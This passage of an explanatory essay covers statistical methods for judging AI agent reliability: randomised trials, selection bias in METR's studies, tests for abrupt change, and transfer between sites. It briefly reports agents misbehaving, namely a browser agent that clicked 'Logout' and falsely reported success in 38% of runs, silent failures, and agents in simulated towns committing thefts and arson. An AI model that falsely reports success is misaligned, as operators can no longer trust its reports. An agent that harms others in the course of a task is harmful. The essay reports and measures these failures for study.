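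Even with random assignment, the two versions must not influence each other. They could do so by writing to a shared memory, or when a customer whom one version turned down tries again and gets the other. Assigning customers instead of requests keeps returning customers on the same version, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare. The graders should not know which version they are checking. The operator should count every session under the version it was assigned to, even if staff moved it to the other one. If staff move difficult requests away from the new version and the operator then leaves those out, the new version will look better than it is.

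The difference could also be due to chance, which is the main obstacle for a small shop. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 1.5% to 0.75%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the shop needs about 3,100 requests for each version. At 50 requests a week, this takes more than two years. A more frequent outcome is easier to study. To detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of requests that the agent passes to staff, the shop needs about 430 requests for each version, which takes 17 weeks in total.

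A user who can't change the agent's code can still randomise its settings. One person who replied to Cherny had lost about a day's work to poor output, set effort to the maximum, and had not had a terrible session since. This may well have been the right decision, but the sessions after a terrible one are likely to be better even if the setting has no effect. Tossing a coin before each session to choose between medium and maximum effort, and recording how the session went, would give much better evidence after a few weeks.

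### What METR's trials show about impressions and selection

METR has run two randomised trials of AI tools in real software work. The trials measured how long developers took to finish tasks, not how often an agent failed, so they don't directly measure reliability. But they show how much experienced users can misjudge a tool, and how a randomised trial can go wrong.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Listing the tasks first matters because AI can change how people define a task. A developer using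 AI might split the same work into more pieces, which would raise the count of finished tasks without any gain.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had used the tools for months and still got the direction of the effect wrong. An operator's impression that an agent has improved since the last update deserves similar caution.

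Becker and colleagues stress that the result applies to early-2025 tools and to experts on large projects they knew well. It also measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, since developers could choose not to. The developers knew which tasks allowed AI and reported their own times, although most recorded their screens.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR (2026) published these figures in February 2026 but warned that they are only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

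The coin toss was fair, but it applied only to the developers who agreed to take part and the tasks they chose to submit. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

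Other problems arose after the toss. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that the toss had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who did other work while an agent ran also found it hard to say how much time a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much selection could matter. It puts METR's overall speedup at 6%, or 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large speedups. METR has also estimated speedups without a trial, by having a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates suggest that AI made the seven between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks. The author regards this as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially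 lower.

Assigning sessions automatically can avoid much of this trouble. If the software picks a version at random when a request arrives, staff at the refund shop can't hold the request back to keep it from a version they dislike. They can still cancel or take over a session once they see which version is handling it, so the shop should report how often this happened under each version.

### When an effect is large enough without a control

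Some effects are so large that a before-and-after comparison doesn't need a control group. Suppose the refund agent loses access to the payment system and all 150 refunds in three weeks fail. The operator replaces an expired password, and the next 50 refunds all go through. No seasonal pattern, trend or run of luck could plausibly explain that change.

In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) discuss medical treatments whose effects are clear from a before-and-after comparison. One example is defibrillation, which can restore a normal heartbeat within moments in patients who would otherwise die. They suggest that when a treatment changes the rate of an outcome by a factor of about ten or more, the effect is very probably real, even if other factors contributed to its size. The evidence is stronger if the condition was stable beforehand and changed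 soon after treatment, because any other cause would have had to act at the same time.

The refund shop's data fall far short of showing that its new prompt worked. Failures fell from five to one, a factor of five, but with so few failures, the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 0.6 to more than 200. Because the interval includes values below 1, the data don't rule out that the prompt made things worse.

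A large ratio can also mislead if the counting method changed. The count from Vanik's stop hook jumped suddenly from zero to 173, far more than a factor of ten, but installing the hook could have produced that jump on its own. This error is easy to make with logs, because a new counter often starts on the same day as the fix or the complaint that prompted it. Before relying on a very large effect, an operator should run the current counter over the old records.

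## How can an abrupt change in reliability be told from a gradual one?

An agent's failure rate can fall tenfold overnight or over a year, and averages from before and after will look the same either way. Operators often call such an improvement a phase transition, meaning that the agent went from not working to working within a month. Checking this claim requires measurements from the time in between, and the right check depends on what the person making the claim means.

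### Three meanings of "phase transition"

In physics, a phase transition is a sharp change in a system's behaviour as a control parameter varies. Water at normal pressure stays liquid as it warms from 20 to 99 °C, then boils at 100 °C. The change depends on temperature, not time. An equivalent claim about an agent would name a parameter, such as the number of tools or the share of tool calls that fail, and give the value at which reliability drops sharply. To support it, an experimenter would hold everything else constant and measure the failure rate at many closely spaced values of that parameter.

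Operators more often mean a jump in a time series, where a failure rate that was steady or drifting slowly changes within days and stays at its new level. To show this, they need frequent measurements before and after the change, with the same kinds of task and the same graders. The late May shift that Zhang and Esposito could not explain is a candidate. The early cluster of failures in Helwig's record is a weaker candidate because he was fixing the causes one after another.

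Finally, a gradual gain can cross a threshold of usefulness. A developer may have no use for an agent that completes 30% of tasks but delegate nearly everything to one that completes 60%, even if the improvement took a year. The evidence for this would be a threshold (preferably set in advance), success rates on both sides of it, and records showing that people changed how they worked when the agent crossed it.

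### How steady improvement can look sudden

A small improvement in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the success rate of a long task. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task's success rate is p⁵⁰. That rate is 22% when p is 97%, 61% when p is 99%, and 95% when p is 99.9%. Someone who sees only the outcomes of whole tasks will see a mostly failing agent become a mostly successful one, although the success rate of each step rose by less than three percentage points.

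But going from 97% to 99.9% cuts failures per step by a factor of 30, which would normally take a while. Suppose that the failure rate per step halves every four months:

| Month | Failures per step | Success on 50 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2% | 36% | 2% |
| 8 | 1% | 61% | 13% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 0.25% | 88% | 61% |

On long tasks, each halving of the error rate per step roughly replaces the success rate with its square root. The largest possible gain is from 25% to 50%, so four months of this progress can't add much more than 25 points, however many steps the task has. Extra steps delay the rise without making it steeper. Compounding can therefore make a year of steady progress look like a transformation, but it can't explain so large a change within a few weeks.

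The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. When failures are correlated, it usually underestimates how many tasks the agent completes. Suppose steps succeed 99.9% of the time in half of an agent's tasks and 95% of the time in the other half. The average success rate per step is 97.45%, so the formula gives a completion rate of 27% for 50-step tasks. The agent actually completes 51%, because it completes nearly all of the easy ones. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) instead calls the formula an upper bound, because real errors are often correlated and can cascade. But cascades make no difference here, since the formula already counts a task as failed after its first error. The formula overestimates the completion rate if steps get harder as a task goes on, and underestimates it if the agent repairs its own mistakes.

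METR's time horizons show how far real agents are from this simple model. If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For the model Claude Opus 4.5, METR first estimated 27 minutes for 80% success, less than a tenth of the 4 hours 49 minutes it estimated for 50%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

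One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Another reason is that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and lower the 80% figure, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

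METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as

1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.6. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, which raises the success rate on tasks of any given length by at most ten points, for example from 45% to 55%. A smooth trend in METR's horizons therefore implies an even gentler rise in success rates than the table above.

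All-or-nothing scoring can also make progress look abrupt. Around 2022, researchers reported that abilities such as multi-digit arithmetic appeared suddenly as language models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, pointed out that the tests gave credit only for exact answers. When they scored GPT-3 models on how close each answer was, arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the sudden gains they found in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

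Jason Wei, whose 2022 paper had popularised the idea, replied that people who ask for a sum want exactly the right answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later found that some abilities do appear only after a model's training loss falls below a certain level, even when they are measured with continuous scores. Wei's point applies to a shop that issues refunds, since a payment is either correct or it isn't. But if the shop also records how many steps of each failed run were right, it can detect improvement before the failure rate falls.

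Sparse observations have a similar effect. A developer who gave up on agents in October 2025 and tried them again ten weeks later, in late December, would have experienced several modest improvements as one large one, because OpenAI and Anthropic released at least three new models in that time.

Users also change what they delegate, which can hide an abrupt change in reliability or appear to create one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session's work rose by 27%, though the value estimates are coarse and depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. If people bring harder work as the agent improves, its success rate in use will understate the improvement. If they suddenly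 start delegating long tasks, the number of long tasks completed will jump even if the agent stayed the same.

### Testing for a break

A break test compares a smooth trend with a trend that jumps at some date. The model with the jump has an extra parameter, so it always fits the existing data at least as well as the same trend without the jump. A fairer test compares how well the two models predict data that the analyst didn't use to fit them.

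Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this approach to four measures of progress, including METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, used each to predict the next six months, then added one observation and repeated. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and another to the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

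Epoch AI checked how stable the ranking was by leaving out observations and comparing the curves again. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well as the pair of lines. The analysis is strong evidence that progress on these measures sped up, but much weaker evidence that it did so abruptly. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion about METR's data after fitting several shapes of trend, including one that levels off.

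If an analyst names the date of a suspected change in advance, a jump of about two standard errors is significant at the 5% level. An analyst who tries every date and reports the one with the strongest result has many chances of a false positive, so the test must be stricter. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, calculated that the jump must be about three standard errors for a change in the average level anywhere in the middle 70% of a long series. An operator who notices a good month and then claims that the agent changed that month has also, informally, searched for the date.

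Even a real change is hard to date. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* places the speed-up in April 2024 on Epoch's own index and in October 2024 on METR's time horizons. It links the speed-up to reasoning models, which first came out in September 2024. In the discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one participant judged from the plot that the break could have come at any time up to about mid-2024.

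A short series rarely shows whether a change was abrupt or gradual. For the refund shop's six failures, the best-fitting model with a jump at week five makes the recorded dates about 4.3 times as probable as a constant failure rate does, and the best-fitting steady decline makes them 2.9 times as probable. The dates are therefore only about 1.5 times as probable under the jump as under the decline, which is very weak evidence for an abrupt change.

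When a rate jumps halfway through a series, showing that the change was abrupt takes about four times as many measurements as showing that there was a change. This is because a straight line accounts for about three quarters of the variation that the jump causes, so only the other quarter distinguishes the jump from a steady trend. Suppose the shop's success rate jumps from 88% to 94%, and staff check 100 requests a month, which gives each monthly figure a standard error of about three points. Even if the shop knows which date to test, for 80% power it needs about eight months of data to detect the change and about 31 months to rule out a steady rise. Checking 400 requests a month would cut the 31 months to about eight.

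Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* tried such a comparison on a short series. The data came from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the agents' solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. Entropic Thoughts left out one point at a time and predicted it from the others, using three models of the share of solutions that maintainers would accept:

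| Model | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0100 |
| One jump in late 2024 | 0.0117 |
| Steady rise | 0.0129 |

The post's conclusion that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year is too strong. When data points are few and noisy, a constant can predict best even during a real improvement, because estimating a slope adds more error than it removes. The data also end with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

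An early sign of change in a short series can turn out to be right. METR's first report on time horizons, in March 2025, suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this suggestion rested on six data points. With more models and tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

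### Did coding agents start to work in December 2025?

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents "just don't work". On 26 February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. He said the change had not been gradual, credited better models that could keep going through long tasks, and added that there were "a number of asterisks".

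Andrej Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He warned that agents still made subtle conceptual errors and that people should watch them closely on code that matters. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes his main example, a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes. He said the job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

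Read literally, the claim is about a jump in a time series. METR's horizons bear on it most directly, although they measure performance on self-contained tasks and not reliability in a deployment:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

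The first two rows come from January 2026, before METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

Opus 4.5, one of the models that changed Karpathy's mind, shows no sign of a jump. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's horizon, they would have passed six hours by the time Opus 4.5 came out, but Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.3 hours. Its 80% horizon, which is closer to what people mean by reliability, was similar to those of earlier models. METR also called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released the same month, an "on-trend improvement".

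The intervals are too wide to rule out a jump, though. They overlap heavily, but the comparison is stronger than the overlap makes it look, because the models attempted many of the same tasks. The estimates also depend a great deal on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

METR's series has a larger rise in February, when Opus 4.6 more than doubled the horizon of a model released two and a half months earlier. That rise came too late to explain what Karpathy noticed in December, although it came before he wrote his post. The rise also depends on a handful of tasks. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the difference almost entirely to a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.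 Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

Epoch AI's index shows no jump in December either. Epoch reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A lasting jump in general capability would have put the models released after December above the earlier line. But the index averages many kinds of test, so it might not show a jump limited to long coding tasks.

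Usage data are more relevant to whether agents crossed a threshold of usefulness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced sharp jumps. The median stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

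This smooth rise is weak evidence against Karpathy's account. If thousands of developers each switched abruptly, but in different weeks, the total would still rise smoothly. The number of users was also growing quickly, and new users tend to give the agent less freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That fits a large improvement, but figures from only the start and end of the period can't show whether it was abrupt.

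None of these data concern a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because nobody varied one parameter while holding the rest constant. The models, harnesses, users and tasks all changed over those months.

### What would confirm the claim

Karpathy's claim is most plausible as a claim about usefulness, and he did write that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". Suppose a job takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. Delegating it takes ten minutes for writing the request and checking the result. If the agent fails, the developer loses another 20 minutes and then does the job by hand. With success probability p, the expected time in minutes is

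10 + (1 − p) × 80

This is less than 60 minutes once p exceeds 37.5%, so a rise from 35% to 45% would be enough for the developer to switch from doing every such job by hand to delegating all of them. On METR's curve for Opus 4.5, that rise requires one doubling of the horizon, which takes three to four months at the recent pace.

A threshold can explain an abrupt change in how somebody works without any jump in the agent's reliability. It explains less well why the change felt enormous, because at 45% success the developer saves only six minutes an hour. Part of the reason may be that Karpathy's main benefit was being able to take on projects he otherwise wouldn't have done, rather than speed. He said these projects would not have been worth the effort before.

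To test this, researchers could collect several hundred jobs that developers were considering delegating in autumn 2025, and ask developers in advance what success rate would make each kind of job worth delegating. They would then run the models released between summer 2025 and spring 2026 on the same jobs, several times each, and have developers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. The results would support Karpathy's claim if the share of job types with success rates above the developers' thresholds rose steeply with the November and December releases and much less with the releases before and after. Running the old models in the new harnesses, and the new models in the old ones, would help separate the effect of the models from that of the harnesses.

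Companies that sell coding agents could use their own records to check the claim about users' behaviour. For people who used an agent throughout those months, they could find the week in which each person began to delegate most of their code, and see whether those weeks cluster in December. The experiment with old models is more urgent, because vendors withdraw models. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for its new task set, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

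## Do results from one deployment hold in another?

Suppose a shop has checked 10,000 refunds handled by its agent and found 500 failures. Its failure rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 4.6% to 5.4%. If a second shop installs the same agent, the failure rate it should expect depends mostly on how much the rate varies between shops. The first shop can't measure that variation by checking more of its own refunds.

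Suppose the true failure rates across all shops using this agent average 5%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 100%, 95% of shops have rates between about 0.3% and 15%. The second shop's rate could plausibly be anywhere in that range, even if the first shop checked a million refunds.

### One shop is one observation

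A random-effects model treats each site's true failure rate as a random draw from a population of sites:

observed rate = average over all sites + this site's deviation + sampling error

The standard deviation of the sites' deviations is τ, which is 4 points in this example. With n independent runs at a site and a failure rate of about p, the variance of the observed rate around the overall average is roughly

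τ² + p(1 − p)/n

For the first shop, τ² is 0.0016 and the sampling part is about 0.000005. More runs shrink only the sampling part, which is already negligible. Milletarì and Kundu derive the same split for tasks within a benchmark, where extra runs can't replace extra tasks. Similarly, a vendor who wants to know the average failure rate across shops needs data from more shops. The first shop's 10,000 runs estimate that average about as precisely as one run at each of 30 different shops would.

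One shop isn't enough to estimate τ either, because a standard deviation measures the spread of several values and one shop provides only one. Its 5% could come from a typical shop in a population where the average is 5%, or from an unusually good shop where the average is 12%. Splitting the log by week doesn't help, since the refund policy, tools and staff are the same every week.

Even with several shops, τ is hard to estimate. Suppose each shop has so many runs that sampling error hardly matters, and the measured standard deviation between shops is 4 points:

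| Shops measured | Margin of error for the average rate | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 5 | ±5.0 points | 2.4 to 11.5 points |
| 20 | ±1.9 points | 3.0 to 5.8 points |
| 100 | ±0.8 points | 3.5 to 4.6 points |

These figures assume a bell curve, so they are rough for failure rates, which can't fall below zero. The range for one new shop is also wider than the margin of error for the average. Measuring 100 shops would give a precise average, but the next shop's rate could still be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%.

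### How much the setting matters

Companies usually keep data about their deployments private, so much of the evidence on how reliability varies comes from experiments that vary the agent's setting. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* tested a coding agent on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations. The information given to the agent had the largest effect on its results, ahead of the time limit and the size of the model. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, which leaves a large share for differences between configurations. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it.

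Two shops that run the same model but give it different documentation may therefore have quite different failure rates. A longer time limit might help one but not the other. However, the study used only one family of models, and its tasks were very different from handling refunds.

Whether newer models are more reliable can also depend on the setting. Rabanser and colleagues measured how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Recent models generally did better at this on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, but not noticeably on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA, where some of the newest did worse. According to Princeton's tracker of these results, an agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa. Each benchmark had its own harness, so the difference could come from the harness as well as the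 tasks. Operators often change both when they move an agent to a new site.

Other agents are also part of the setting. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each starting with ten agents and the same roles and rules. In four towns, every agent used the same model. The fifth town mixed all four models. The violation rates below count punches, thefts and arson as a share of all actions:

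| Model | All agents on this model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The tenfold drop for Grok fits this idea, but it comes from only three agents, one of which committed nine of their ten violations. The all-Grok town lost its entire population within four days, so the two rates may come from very different stages of a town's development. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town and make no causal claims.

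Agents can also differ widely when they share both a model and a setting. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so someone who observed only one of them could have badly misjudged the other two.

Two deployments that use the same model name may not run the same model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) warns that a model can behave differently depending on which company hosts it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that how often agents did damage varied with the host and with quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. But capability varied along with them, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of host or quantization.

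### A general claim withdrawn

A developer testing browser agents on a login task found that one running on Llama-3.3-70B would log in, click the "Logout" link that had just appeared, and report success. It falsely reported success in 34 of 89 runs (38%). The developer claimed that this was a general property of browser agents, then built two similar tasks to reproduce it. Neither produced the failure in ten runs, so the developer withdrew the claim. Two other models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, passed the original login task in all 20 of their runs.

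The developer then suggested that reliability depends on the combination of model and task. On a deletion task, Mistral failed silently in 12 of 20 runs and gpt-oss in only two. On a counting task, gpt-oss had 20 silent failures and Mistral had 18. But a gap of two failures in 20 runs could easily be chance, so these results don't establish that the ranking reverses.

The login task also shows how small samples can exaggerate differences. The Llama agent's failure rate ranged from 10% to 60% over eight sessions, but most sessions had only ten runs, and a constant rate of 38% would typically produce about as much spread. The developer nevertheless concluded that the rate was unstable. Anyone estimating τ from several sites has to subtract this sampling error, or the sites will seem more different than they are.

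### Wider samples are still selected

Studies of many deployments don't depend on a single site, but they have the same selection problem as published case reports. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. Some of the 86 systems served hundreds of users and others more than a million a day, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One interviewed team had to keep older models running because newer ones could break its workflows, so a better model doesn't guarantee a better agent even at the same site.

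The interviews began with teams in the researchers' professional network, and the survey went out through Berkeley events and social media. A team that had tried an agent and abandoned it would not be among the 86. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study also covers how teams build and evaluate agents, not how often each agent fails, so it can't be used to estimate τ.

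For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures from 229 software projects on GitHub. The median project contributed three failures, and the largest contributed only 8.9% of the total. Their main comparisons hardly changed when they resampled whole projects instead of single failures.

The 229 projects are not a random sample of deployed agents, and a collection of failures includes no count of successful runs. Li and colleagues also classified 397 failures described in research papers. Faults in external tools and services made up 26% of the GitHub failures but only 3% of those in the papers. Developers probably report a broken connection more readily than a subtle planning error, while researchers may find the planning error more interesting. A new site can't use either percentage to predict what share of its own failures will come from external tools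 and services.

### Why a mechanism may transfer when its rate does not

A failure rate depends on how often the triggering situation arises, how often the agent then goes wrong, and how often something stops the error. Suppose the refund agent miscalculates 80% of refunds for orders paid partly with a voucher. At the first shop, 1% of requests involve such orders, so the mistake affects 0.8% of all requests. At the second shop, 15% do, so it affects 12%. If the second shop's staff catch three quarters of these mistakes before any money moves, 3% of requests still end in a wrong payment. The agent makes the same mistake at both shops, but neither shop could have predicted its failure rate from the other's.

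Before installing the agent, the second shop can count its own voucher orders and multiply by 80%. This gives a much better forecast than copying the first shop's overall rate. The 80% may change if the second shop's vouchers work differently, so the shop should check it by replaying some of its old voucher orders.

The browser test's developer added three links at the top of the page, which moved the "Logout" link from first to fourth place. The failure rate dropped from 38% to zero in 26 runs, although the agent hadn't changed. By the developer's account, the agent still didn't recognise that it had finished, but the link it would have clicked had moved. Another page layout could bring the failure back.

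*Identical Runs, Different Results*, a study of coding agents on one prediction task, reports that the phenomena it found should appear elsewhere but "their sizes may not".

Li and colleagues found some evidence that the same types of failure recur. After finalizing a list of 65 types, they applied it to 69 failures from later research papers, and 68 fitted an existing type. The list includes general categories for failures without a clear specific cause, which makes it easier for a failure to fit. It is still a useful checklist for an operator who wants to know what could go wrong at a new site.

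### What can justify a transfer

The strongest reason to expect the same result elsewhere is a known mechanism in ordinary code that both sites run. If a payment limit blocks every refund above £50 at the first shop, it should do so at the second, provided that the agent has no other way to pay. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to banks that build many agents on one platform. A tested claim about the platform, for example that no agent can reach data outside its authorised context, would apply to every agent built on it. The claim would cover what the agents can't do, but not whether they do their work well.

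Shared code also spreads faults. Hsu and colleagues point out that a compromised tool or an overly broad permission can appear in every agent on a platform at once. Ten shops on one vendor's platform therefore provide less evidence about the platform's reliability than ten shops whose agents fail independently.

**Similar tasks and a similar harness** also make transfer more plausible. Hsu and colleagues count the model version, harness, tools, agent's credentials and hosting environment as part of a deployment's identity. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems. The second shop can use this list to note every difference from the first. It should also compare refund policies and product mixes, since the same software can face much harder requests at one shop than at the other.

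A vendor can test whether a result depends on such differences by repeating the test at sites chosen to differ. To find out whether a new prompt helps refund agents in general, it might choose a shop with a long refund policy, one with many foreign customers and one with an old payment system. Success at all three would be more convincing than success at three nearly identical shops, and failure at one would suggest where the prompt stops working.

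As with Vercel's five queries, if the prompt helped at all five of five randomly chosen shops, the 95% lower bound on the share of shops where it helps would be only 55%. Raising that bound to 90% would take 29 shops without an exception. These figures are only a rough guide if the shops were chosen deliberately. They also assume that each shop ran a good enough comparison to know whether the prompt helped.

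**A local trial** measures the new site directly. Suppose the second shop checks its first 200 refunds and finds four failures. The trial alone gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.5% to 5.0%. Combining it with the known spread of rates across shops narrows the interval only slightly, to about 0.8% to 4.7%. When rates differ by 4 points between shops, what is known about the other shops carries only as much weight as about 29 local runs. If rates differed by 1 point, it would carry as much weight as about 470 runs, more than the trial's 200.

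In a working draft circulated for comment in September 2026, Hsu and colleagues likewise accept a vendor's assessment as evidence but want the institution to test each deployment in its own environment. At a higher level of assurance, an independent assessor would run the same tests. The second shop can start with a simpler version of the local test, in which the agent proposes each refund and an employee approves it, so that failures in the trial don't cost money.
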